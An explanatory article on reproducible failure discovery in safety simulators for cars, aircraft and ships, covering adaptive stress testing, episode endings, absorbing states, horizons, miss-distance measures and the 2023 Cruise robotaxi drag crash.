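# Reproducible failure discovery in simulators: episodes, terminal states and random seeds

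## What a simulator test consists of

Simulation-based testing means running the software that controls a car, an aircraft or a robot inside a computer model of its surroundings to find out whether and under what conditions it fails. Engineers test this way because the failures they care about most are rare, dangerous and expensive to wait for. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers do. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

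A simulated failure is much less useful if nobody can reproduce it. Reproducible failure discovery means setting up the test so that whoever finds a failure can replay it on demand, from the same start and through the same events.

### The parts and the loop

The system under test is the controller or software whose safety is in question. The simulated world around it includes the road or airspace, the weather, the sensors and any other vehicles or people. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a requirement such as "the car shall not collide with pedestrians" concerns both the car and the pedestrians. Testers therefore have to simulate the two together.

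Simulated time advances in discrete steps. The state at a given step is the full description of the world and the system under test at that moment, including whatever memory the controller keeps. A disturbance is a random influence on the simulated world at one step, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's swerve. One step goes like this:

1. The system under test receives an observation of the state, often a partial or noisy one, and chooses an action, such as braking.
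2. The simulator draws a disturbance from a probability distribution that the testers have built from data or expert judgement.
3. The world moves forward one step. The current state, the action and the disturbance together determine where it goes.
4. A check asks whether the new state belongs to the failure event, the set of states that count as a failure. If it does, the run ends. It also ends at the horizon, the maximum number of steps a run may last. Otherwise the loop starts again.

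Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the loop as two equations:

$$\mu_{t+1}, a_t = \mathcal{M}(\mu_t, o_t), \qquad z_{t+1}, o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(z_t, a_t, x_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the system under test, with internal state $\mu$, observation $o$ and action $a$. $\mathcal{E}$ is the simulated world, with state $z$ and disturbance $x$. The only random quantity in either equation is $x_t$, so the starting state and the list of disturbances determine the rest of the run. A failure can therefore be reproduced by replaying its disturbances from the same starting state, provided the list contains all the randomness. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) covers the case where the system under test itself behaves randomly, by giving the disturbance separate components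 for the observation, the system under test and the movement of the world.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simulated crosswalk test. A car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, and a pedestrian sets out from 2 metres away at 1 metre per second. The disturbance at each step changes the pedestrian's movement and adds noise to the car's sensors, and the failure event is a collision. To run the test, a program needs only three simulator functions, which reset the simulator to its initial state, advance it by a step, and report whether the run has ended. None of them requires access to the software's internals, so testers can treat the system as a black box, by choice or necessity. Lee and colleagues, for example, received the aircraft collision-avoidance system they tested as a compiled program whose internal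 state they could not read.

### Paths and their probabilities

A run, or episode, is one simulation from a fixed initial state to its end. Its path is the sequence of states and disturbances during the run.

At the start, a gap of 2 cells separates a vehicle from an obstacle. The vehicle's controller behaves in one fixed way, so only the random disturbance changes the gap. At each step the gap shrinks by one cell with probability 1/8, stays the same with probability 3/4, and grows by one cell with probability 1/8. A gap of 0 is a collision, which ends the run and leaves the gap at 0 (an absorbing state). A run lasts at most 3 steps (the horizon).

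The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, each given the state in which it occurs:

$$P(\text{path}) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

Three steps allow 25 different paths, because a run that collides at step 2 has no third step. Only three of them end in a collision:

| Disturbances | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| shrink, shrink | 2, 1, 0 | 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 |
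| shrink, stay, shrink | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/256 |
| stay, shrink, shrink | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 3/4 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/256 |

The failure probability is the sum over the failing paths: 1/64 + 3/256 + 3/256 = 5/128, or about 3.9%.

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, all of which can be done from the table. Falsification means finding any failing path, so any row will do. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing path with the highest probability, which is the two-step collision at 1/64. Failure probability estimation means finding the total probability of failure, which is 5/128. The most likely failure accounts for only 40% of that total, so a tester can understand it well and still not know about most of the risk.

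Nobody can draw up such a table for a real system, so testers have to sample paths or search for them. With three possible disturbances per step, a 50-step run already has about 7 × 10²³ disturbance sequences. Lee and colleagues allowed their simulated aircraft encounters up to 50 steps, and their disturbances were continuous rather than limited to three options.

People who search for failures often describe the loop as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. In each state, a decision-maker takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the process moves to a next state that depends only on the current state and that action. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the run. When the decision-maker is a program searching for failures, "action" means the disturbance it picks, and the braking or steering of the system under test is part of how the state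 changes.

Lee and colleagues set the reward at an ordinary step to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. In the gap example, the two-step collision has a total reward of ln(1/8) + ln(1/8) ≈ −4.16, and the other two have totals of about −4.45 each. The most likely failing path has the largest total of all failing paths.

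### Why random sampling is slow

The obvious way to find a failure is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the simulator repeatedly with freshly drawn disturbances. Each run is an independent trial that fails with probability $p$. Let $N$ be the average number of runs up to and including the first failure. At least one run is always needed, and with probability $1-p$ it doesn't fail and the tester has to start over, so $N = 1 + (1-p)N$, which gives $N = 1/p$. For the gap example, that is 128/5, or about 26 runs.

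The number of runs before the first collision varies widely around the average. The chance that 26 runs of the gap example contain no collision is (123/128)²⁶, about 35%. A tester needs 76 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the failure probability takes far more runs, since the relative standard error of the estimate after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 2,460 runs, even though this failure is not rare by the standards of the field.

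When the failure probability is smaller, the estimate may give almost no information. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) examines a structural failure with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 67,000 trials. It reports 30 repetitions at each of several budgets, and most of the estimates at the small budgets were exactly zero.

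Driving and flying simulators give similar figures. For *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) ran roughly 800 million random simulations of a car at an intersection. These took three weeks and produced about 5,000 collisions, or one in 160,000 runs. Lee and colleagues compared random sampling with a guided search on 100 aircraft encounters, with equal computing time for both methods. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which is called a near mid-air collision. The guided search found more failures as computing time increased, while random sampling found none at any computing time they tried.

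How long random testing takes to find a failure depends heavily on the quality of the system under test. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a self-driving truck, with random errors in the vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. When a simple textbook car-following model controlled the truck, 40.1% of random runs ended in a collision. When a commercial planner controlled it, 2,000 random runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to about 0.15%.

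Adaptive stress testing, the guided search that Lee and colleagues describe, found collisions in runs using the commercial planner, although none had occurred in 2,000 random runs. After 1,000 training runs, the search produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Because it had learned to pick harmful errors, that percentage does not directly measure how often the truck would crash under randomly drawn errors.

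### Why a tester wants to see the failure again

A failure that can't be reproduced may take just as much work to find again. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers, almost 85% of whom had used simulation for testing, and identified lack of reproducibility as one of the ten main obstacles. One respondent complained that resetting Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, "was not repeatable enough to get good data."

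A repeated failure is useful first for debugging. An engineer who suspects the braking logic wants to rerun the same collision with extra logging, and then perhaps pause it two steps before impact. If the reruns differ, the engineer is no longer studying the same collision.

A tester also needs the original failure to check a repair. Suppose someone changes the controller in the gap example, runs the simulator once with new random disturbances, and sees no collision. That is very little evidence that the change worked, because the original controller also avoids a collision in 96% of its runs. The tester would need 76 runs without a collision to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that the change did nothing. If the tester can replay the disturbances from the original collision, one run shows whether the new controller avoids a collision under them. But the replay tests only that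 path. A repair that prevented only the two-step collision would leave the other two collision paths, which have a combined probability of 2.3%.

Test results also have to convince the system's developers. Lee and colleagues showed the near mid-air collisions they had found to the team developing the collision-avoidance system. In one group of cases, three aircraft received the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers recognised this as a known weakness of the system, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each of three aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers could not have made that diagnosis if they had been told only that the search had found some failures.

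### Repeatable and realistic are different things

A run can be repeatable in two senses. Trace determinism means that repeated runs produce identical records at every step. Verdict repeatability means that they produce the same pass or fail result, even if the records differ. In the gap example, suppose one run goes shrink, stay, shrink and its repeat goes stay, shrink, shrink. Both end in a collision at step 3, so the verdict repeats, but the traces differ because the gap after the first step is 1 in the first run and 2 in the second.

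If the check looks only at the trace, identical traces always get identical verdicts, but different traces can also get the same verdict. A real simulator can fail to reproduce the trace or the verdict. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain that rerunning the same test input may produce different trajectories, measured outcomes or verdicts. A simulator normally draws its disturbances from a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is determined entirely by a starting value, the seed. Fixing the seed makes the generator's output repeatable, but timing and parallel computation can still make runs diverge.

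A repeatable verdict may be enough to decide whether a software version passes, but debugging requires the same trace and the same outcome, according to *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021). The paper allows small variation within a stated tolerance.

Neither property guarantees that a simulator matches the real world. Chance and colleagues borrow from manufacturing the distinction between precision, which is how closely repeated results agree with one another, and accuracy, which is how closely their average agrees with the true value. A simulator can have perfect precision and poor accuracy. Suppose that on the real road the gap shrinks with probability 1/4, stays the same with probability 1/2 and grows with probability 1/4. The true failure probability is then 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 1/8, more than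 three times the simulated figure, even if the simulator replays every one of its collisions exactly.

The difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the reality gap. In their review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues describe two ways it misleads testers. Testers gain false confidence when failures that happen in reality don't appear in the simulator. A simulator can also produce failures that would not happen in reality, and engineers then spend time on false alarms caused by defects in the simulator. The researchers treat variation between repeated runs as separate from the reality gap, but note that it makes the gap harder to measure.

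Testers have to find out by experiment whether a simulated failure carries over to the physical machine. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks. They compared it with a purely simulated copy and with two mixed set-ups, one that fed simulated sensor data to the real vehicle and one that inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data. Failures did not always transfer between the set-ups. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in how the vehicle responded to commands. The tracks were a few metres across, so the result may not scale to full-size cars, but it fits the views of practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies. They regarded realism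 as relative to the purpose of the test, since a simulator good enough for planning and control may still be unsuitable for testing perception.

Testers can also choose disturbances without trying to match reality. Warner and colleagues set the sensor noise at the upper limit that a safety specification would allow, instead of measuring the errors of the truck's actual sensors. They argued that any sensor meeting the specification should do as well or better. The argument depends on smaller errors never making the planner behave worse, which is plausible for most situations but not guaranteed by the simulator.

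## Choosing what ends a simulated run

Before the first run, a tester has to decide where runs start, which states count as failures, which count as a safe finish, how long a run may last, and what to measure at the end. These decisions determine which failures a search can find, and a replay has to use the same settings.

Adaptive stress testing ends a run at the first failure event or at the horizon, whichever comes first, so it leaves out everything that happens after that failure. In one real crash, the defect that led to a recall appeared only after the impact.

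### The starting state

Every run in a search starts from the same state, which the tester must choose. Lee and colleagues drew the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, then kept them fixed for the whole search. They searched from 100 starting states and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed one. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and only for the starting state it used.

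A small change to the starting conditions can greatly change how many steps a search needs to find a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) started a pedestrian either 2 or 4 metres from the centre of an approaching car's lane. They estimated that a tree search needs about 491 million simulator steps to find a collision from 2 metres, and about 1.9 million from 4 metres. A pedestrian who starts 4 metres away and keeps walking reaches the lane at about the same time as the car, so the search needs hardly any unusual behaviour to cause a collision.

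### The failure event

Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure, and many of the failures they found were of little use to the car's designers. In two of their three set-ups, the pedestrian was to blame. Only the other set-up, with the 4-metre start, exposed a fault in the car's software, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. The researchers suggested counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. That requires a formal definition of responsibility on the road, which they left to later work.

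A failure event need not involve contact. If the event is a near mid-air collision, for example, the simulator can stop while both aircraft are still flying normally, so it needs no model of what happens when they touch. But it must check their positions often enough to detect the event. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 300 knots, are within the 500-foot horizontal limit for just under a second, so a simulator that checked once a second could miss it.

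If only collisions count as failures, a car that never sets off will pass nearly every test. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, dealt with the same problem when they tested a ship's collision-avoidance system. They counted both collisions and departures from the planned route that lasted longer than a set limit as failures. Without the second condition, a ship could pass by steering away from all traffic and never arriving.

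### Safe finishes and driving benchmarks

A tester can also end a run early because the system under test has reached its destination or is out of danger. This saves computing time but is harmless only if a failure can no longer occur within the horizon. Suppose a run in the gap example counted as an escape and ended when the gap reached 3. With a horizon of 3 steps, no verdict would change, because a gap of 3 cannot close in the two steps that remain. With a horizon of 10 steps, the rule would lower the failure probability from 21.9% to 20.3%, because some vehicles counted as escaped would have collided later.

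Some runs end in neither a pass nor a failure. Sitorus and colleagues also stop a run when two of the other ships collide, because that collision is not evidence about the ship under test. A run cut short by a software crash in the simulator is not a pass or a failure either, and a tester who records it as safe will overstate safety.

Driving benchmarks usually grade whole journeys, so they let a run continue after many kinds of failure. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with a public leaderboard, on which competing driving systems follow set routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a collision lowers the score but does not end the route. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor:

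$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the weight of that type, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50 out of 100. A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then strays more than 30 metres from it also scores 50, because straying that far ends the route.

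| Test | Failures that end the run | Other endings | Failures after which the run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Lee and colleagues | Near mid-air collision | 50 steps | None |
| Ships, Sitorus and colleagues | Collision of the tested ship; long departure from its route | Destination reached; collision between other ships | None |
| Cars, CARLA | Straying over 30 metres from the route; no action for 180 simulated seconds; route timeout; error in the driving software | Route completed; lost connection | Collisions, red lights, stop signs |

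A single score is convenient for ranking driving systems, but a tester who wants to reproduce a failure needs to know whether it happened and at which step. The tester should therefore keep the benchmark's list of infractions as well as the score.

### The horizon

If the horizon is too short, a search misses failures that take time to develop. The gap example shows how much depends on it:

| Horizon (steps) | Failure probability | Possible disturbance sequences | Simulated steps per collision with random sampling |
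|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | No collisions |
| 2 | 1.6% | 9 | 128 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 27 | 76 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 243 | 52 |
| 10 | 21.9% | 59,049 | 42 |

Without a horizon, the failure probability would be 1, because a gap that changes at random in this way eventually closes. A failure probability therefore means little unless the tester also states the horizon.

A longer horizon increases the computation per run and gives a search more disturbance sequences to choose from. The computation per collision can still fall, as the last column shows, because longer runs end in collisions more often. That won't hold for a system where the danger passes after a few seconds, since further steps add computation without producing more failures.

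A tester can choose the horizon by estimating how long the danger takes to develop and adding a margin. Lee and colleagues set up their three-aircraft encounters so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. In their two-aircraft encounters, which advanced in one-second steps, one near mid-air collision occurred at 36 seconds and another at 48, so a 40-second horizon would have missed the second. Koren and colleagues tried horizons of 50, 75 and 100 steps for their crosswalk, and only 100 covered the whole encounter. If many failures occur in the last few allowed steps, it is worth trying a longer horizon, because more may occur soon after the current one ends.

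### Why stop at the first failure

Ending each run at the first failure or at the horizon, whichever comes first, guarantees that the run is finite and has one clear verdict. If a simulated car hits a cyclist and then a wall, the first collision may have caused the second, so counting both could overstate the car's faults. It is simpler to record only the first collision and the step at which it happened.

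The rule also saves computing time, because later steps cannot change the result. The saving is small when failures are rare. In the gap example, the average run lasts 2.98 steps instead of 3. The saving is larger when a guided search finds a failure in most of its runs.

Another reason to end a run at a crash is that the simulated physics is often poor afterwards. Engineers build driving simulators mainly to reproduce normal driving. What follows an impact depends on how metal deforms, how a body moves and how tyres grip, and many simulators model these crudely or not at all. Chance and colleagues also found that repeated runs differ more after a collision.

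### Harm after the first impact

The argument against the rule is that an impact may be only the start of the harm, as in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner, General Motors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet before stopping.

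Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing from that report and its engineering appendix. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. It moved again at 1.83 seconds, reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the second movement to the software that detects a collision and chooses a response. The software classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic, when it should have kept the car still. If simulated runs end at first contact, they cannot expose this defect, however many are run, because the faulty response comes later.

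Such a run would have recorded a collision that began with another driver's mistake, and engineers might well have set it aside. A rule that counts only collisions the car is responsible for could have excluded it, although Koopman points out that the car would have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

After the crash, Cruise reviewed its driving data and ran extensive simulations of similar situations, which took about three weeks. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that a car in the same circumstances would stay where it was.

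One remedy is a second test that starts after the impact, which avoids simulating the impact itself. The initial state could be a stationary car with a person underneath it, and the failure event could be any movement of the car before a human has checked the scene. The horizon can be short, since ten seconds would have covered everything the Cruise car did after the impact.

The starting state is difficult to set up because it has to include the software's memory. Koopman notes that the Cruise car's diagnosis of the impact depended on how it had tracked objects just beforehand, when its own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, a laser distance sensor. If a test began with a correct record of where the pedestrian was, the software might respond correctly and pass. When testers cannot set the software's memory directly, they can replay a run that found a collision and let it continue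 past the impact.

Another remedy is to define the failure event by injury instead of contact. The run then continues until the car has been at rest for some time, and whether the run counts as a failure depends on factors such as the impact speed and how far the car dragged the person. This definition distinguishes a light touch from a fatal blow, which neither the basic form of adaptive stress testing nor CARLA's fixed weights can do. But it relies on a model of injury and on contact physics, which may be the simulator's weakest part.

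For most tests, it seems best to end each run in the main search at the first impact and to test the car's response to impacts separately. The second test can focus on whether the car moves again, which a simulator can usually predict better than injury.

### Measuring how close a safe run came

Most runs end without a failure, and a search learns little from them if they all receive the same score. Miss distance measures how close such a run came to failing. In adaptive stress testing, a run that ends safely receives a penalty equal to its miss distance, so the search favours disturbances that bring the system closer to failure. If no such measure exists, Lee and colleagues suggest a large fixed penalty for every safe run, although this doesn't show which of them came closest to failing.

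The choice of measure can change which runs look promising. Compare two runs of the gap example:

| Disturbances | Gap | Final gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrink, grow, grow | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| stay, stay, stay | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first run came within one cell of a collision, and the second never came closer than two. The first run was therefore closer to failure when measured by the smallest gap, but the second ended with the smaller gap, so a search that used the final gap would favour uneventful runs.

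Koren and colleagues used the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and reported that this made the search converge faster. The final distance can mislead, because a near miss counts as a wide one if the car then drives far away from the pedestrian. Lee and colleagues used the closest approach during the encounter. Sitorus and colleagues used both measures, applying the final separation when a run ended safely and the smallest separation so far when another ship could no longer intercept the one under test.

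Even the closest approach can be a poor measure of how near a run came to the failure event. Lee and colleagues measured it as the straight-line distance between the aircraft, but their failure event has separate limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If one aircraft passes 110 feet directly above another, their miss distance is 110 feet and they are 10 feet outside the vertical limit. If two aircraft pass 505 feet apart at the same altitude, their miss distance is 505 feet, but they are only 5 feet outside the horizontal limit. Dividing each separation by its own limit and taking the larger result would give a measure that falls below 1 only in a failure. It would be 1.1 for the first pair and 1.01 for the second, correctly ranking the second pair as closer to the failure event.

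### When the result comes only at the end

Some systems give no result until the run is complete. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that takes a whole flight plan and predicts the path the aircraft will fly. The software doesn't react to events one at a time, so the researchers treated each waypoint in the plan as a step. At each step, the simulator sampled the direction and distance to the next waypoint and the wind there. It passed the plan to the software and checked the result only after 12 waypoints, because running the software on every partial plan would have taken too much computation.

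The failure event was an inconsistency in a predicted turn. The length of a turn should equal its radius multiplied by the angle of the turn, and a discrepancy of more than 10 feet counted as a failure. The miss distance was

$$d = 100 \log\left(\frac{h}{\max|\beta - \alpha r|}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the length that the software gave for a turn, $\alpha r$ is the length calculated from the angle and radius, and $h$ is the 10-foot limit. The turn with the largest discrepancy determines the result. At the limit, $d$ is zero, and beyond it $d$ is negative, so the formula also measures how severe a failure is.

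The search received its whole reward at the end of the run. The reward for a safe run was $\log p - d$, where $p$ is the probability of the flight plan, and the reward for a failure was 100 times that amount. Multiplying a negative reward by 100 makes it worse, so a slight failure can score lower than a near miss. If $\log p$ is −50, a near miss with $d = 10$ scores −60, but a slight failure with $d = -10$ scores −4,000. The formula therefore favours large errors and can steer the search away from small ones. Moss and colleagues warn that the formula may not suit other problems.

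Each method had 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures and random sampling found 5. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling towards the most promising runs so far, found 24. Routes from an existing navigation database produced none.

For about the first 500 runs, however, adaptive stress testing behaved much like random sampling. Moss and colleagues concluded that the miss distance was a noisy measure of how close a run was to failure. The randomly sampled runs had an average miss distance of 407 and a standard deviation of 65, but the worst of them scored −1,128. There may have been few intermediate runs to lead the search from safe plans to failing ones. Many failures occurred when the simulator generated the same waypoint twice in a row by chance, which fits that explanation. The search became effective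 once it had found some failures to vary.

Some of the 4,394 failures differ only slightly from one another, so they do not all represent separate faults. Each run ends with a predicted path, before any simulated aircraft has tried to fly it. Moss and colleagues note that engineers would have to test each failing plan on the full flight management system, with models of the aircraft and its controls, to find out whether a faulty turn would affect a flight.

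## Treating the end of a run as an absorbing state

Because a run stops at its first failure, runs of the same test can have different lengths. In the gap example, a collision can end a run after two steps, while every safe run lasts three. These differences make it awkward to add up rewards, compare paths or describe where all the runs are at step 3. The usual remedy is to treat the state in which a run ends as an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left. On paper, the run then stays in that state until the horizon.

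The convention concerns bookkeeping, not physics. A car does not freeze when it hits something, and the simulator need not compute the extra steps.

### A state that leads only to itself

Let $P(s, s')$ be the probability that one step takes the simulation from state $s$ to state $s'$. Parker (2011), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, defines $s$ as absorbing if

$$P(s,s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s,s') = 0 \text{ for every } s' \neq s.$$

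A search that collects rewards needs one more condition: after the reward for the ending itself, every further step gives zero.

With this rule, the two-step collision in the gap example goes from 2, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 0, 0. Its probability is 1/8 × 1/8 × 1, which is still 1/64, and its total reward doesn't change either, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Every run now has three steps, and the added steps don't change any run's probability or total reward.

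Safe runs also end, but a gap of 2 is absorbing only at step 3, so the state has to include the step number as well as the gap. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a stack of copies of the world, one for each step. Each step moves the run to the next copy, and the last copy leads only to a terminal state.

The reward for the ending must count only once. Suppose a search program with a horizon of 10 steps gave 10 points for every step spent in the collision state. A collision at step 2 would earn 90 points and a collision at step 10 would earn 10, so the search would favour early collisions whether or not they were likely. Lee and colleagues avoid this by giving the final reward once and nothing afterwards.

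Since all later rewards are zero, the total is the same over the actual steps, the full horizon or an endless sequence. It stays finite without discounting, which is the common practice of multiplying each reward by a factor below 1 for every step before it arrives. Discounting would do harm here. With a factor of 0.9, and leaving aside any fixed reward for the collision, the rewards in the gap example become:

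| Disturbances | Probability | Total reward | Total with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| shrink, shrink | 1/64 | −4.16 | −3.95 |
| stay, shrink, shrink | 3/256 | −4.45 | −3.84 |

The discounted total ranks the less likely collision higher because its improbable disturbances come later, when they count for less. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 so that the sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the path's probability.

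### From "failed at some time" to "failed at the end"

A tester usually wants to know whether a run failed at any time up to the horizon. If failure states are absorbing, the tester can check only the last state instead of the whole path. *Reachability Probabilities* (Katoen, 2011) gives the general result. If we replace every transition out of the target states of a random process with a loop back to the same state, the probability of being in the target at step $n$ equals the probability that the original process reaches the target within $n$ steps.

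The first-passage probability of a step is the probability that a run enters the failure event for the first time at that step. Adding these probabilities over all steps up to the horizon gives the failure probability, with no run counted twice.

The table compares this with what happens if the gap can reopen after a collision, assuming that a "shrink" at a gap of 0 leaves it at 0.

| Step | First collision at this step | Gap is 0, with absorption | Gap is 0, without absorption |
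|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 3/128 | 5/128 | 19/512 |

The difference at step 3 comes from runs that collide at step 2 and then move apart. These runs have a probability of 1/64 × 1/8 = 1/512 and make up 5% of all failures, but checking only the final gap would classify them as safe.

The error grows with the horizon because the vehicles have more time to separate. At 10 steps, the true failure probability is 21.9%, but only 15.2% of runs without absorption end with a gap of 0, so a tester who looked only at the final gap would miss about three in ten failures.

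Sometimes a simulator has to keep running after a failure, for instance so that engineers can study what the car does after an impact. The tester can then store a flag that switches on at the first failure and never switches off. Reading the verdict from this flag has the same effect as absorption, without stopping the simulation.

It helps to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state. If collisions and safe arrivals both led to one state called "finished", the final state would not show whether the run had failed. Katoen also makes forbidden states absorbing when the question is whether a process reaches its target without passing through them. A collision between two other ships fits this pattern because Sitorus and colleagues stop the run when it happens, so nothing later in that run can count as a failure of the ship under test.

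Absorption also allows a tester to compute the failure probability without listing paths. Let $F_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ more steps from state $s$. Parker gives the recursion

$$F_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure state} \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not a failure state} \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

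From a gap of 1, the probability of a collision is 1/8 with one step left and 7/32 with two. From a gap of 2 with two steps left, it is 1/64. From a gap of 3 with two steps left, it is 0. The three-step failure probability is therefore

$$F_3(2) = \tfrac18 \times \tfrac{7}{32} + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac1{64} + \tfrac18 \times 0 = \tfrac{5}{128}.$$

For a 10-step horizon, this means updating a table of 13 possible gaps ten times instead of checking 59,049 disturbance sequences. A real simulator has far too many states for such a table, so many search programs learn to approximate this kind of quantity instead. This makes them sensitive to how a run's ending is recorded.

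### The effect on the most likely failure

With absorption, the most likely failure in the gap example is the two-step collision, at 1/64. Suppose the tester instead made every run draw three disturbances, while still counting any run that touched 0 as a failure. The total failure probability would remain 5/128, but the two-step collision would split into three paths. Its best continuation is "stay", which gives

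$$\tfrac18 \times \tfrac18 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{256}.$$

That is also the probability of each of the two slower collisions, so all three tie as the most likely failure. The danger is the same, but the fast collision's probability has dropped because it now includes the probability of a forced third disturbance that happens after the collision.

With a 10-step horizon, the most likely failing paths would each contain two shrinks and eight stays, in any order. There are 45 such paths, each with a probability of about 0.16%, a tenth of the correct probability of the fast collision. A search for the most likely failure could return any of them, including one in which the vehicles touch only at the last step.

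### Paths of unequal length with continuous disturbances

In the gap example, every extra disturbance multiplies the path's probability by a number below 1, so lengthening a path always makes it less probable. This no longer holds when the disturbance is continuous, such as a sensor error in metres. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so the reward uses its probability density, which is probability per unit of measurement. A density can be greater than 1, and its logarithm is then positive.

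Sitorus and colleagues explain the reward by saying that likely disturbances have a log-likelihood near 0. This holds for probabilities, but they describe the disturbance model as a density, so the reward for a likely disturbance can be well above or below 0, depending partly on the units.

Take a sensor error with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. One failing path has two steps, each with an error of 20 centimetres. Another starts with a step that has no error and then has the same two errors. The log-density rewards are:

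| Path | Errors in metres | Errors in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | −1.23 | −10.44 |
| Three steps | +0.15 | −13.66 |

The longer path has the larger reward in metres, but the shorter path does in centimetres. A search using metres could therefore gain reward by adding uneventful steps before a failure. When paths have the same number of disturbances, changing the units adds the same amount to every total and does not change the ranking.

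In aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found one near mid-air collision at 36 seconds, with a path density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and another at 48 seconds, with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The second density is about twelve times the first, but this ratio does not measure how much more likely the second collision was. The second path has 12 more steps, and a change of units that cut the density of each step by a fifth would make the first density the larger one. The two encounters also began from different starting states. Lee and colleagues call the density an unnormalized measure, and they judged the 48-second encounter to be operationally very unlikely.

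One solution is to compare only paths of equal length and report the most likely failure for each length. Another is to divide the range of each disturbance into intervals of a fixed width and use the probability of the interval that the sampled value falls in. Each extra step then lowers the path's probability again, but the ranking can depend on the chosen width, so the tester has to state it.

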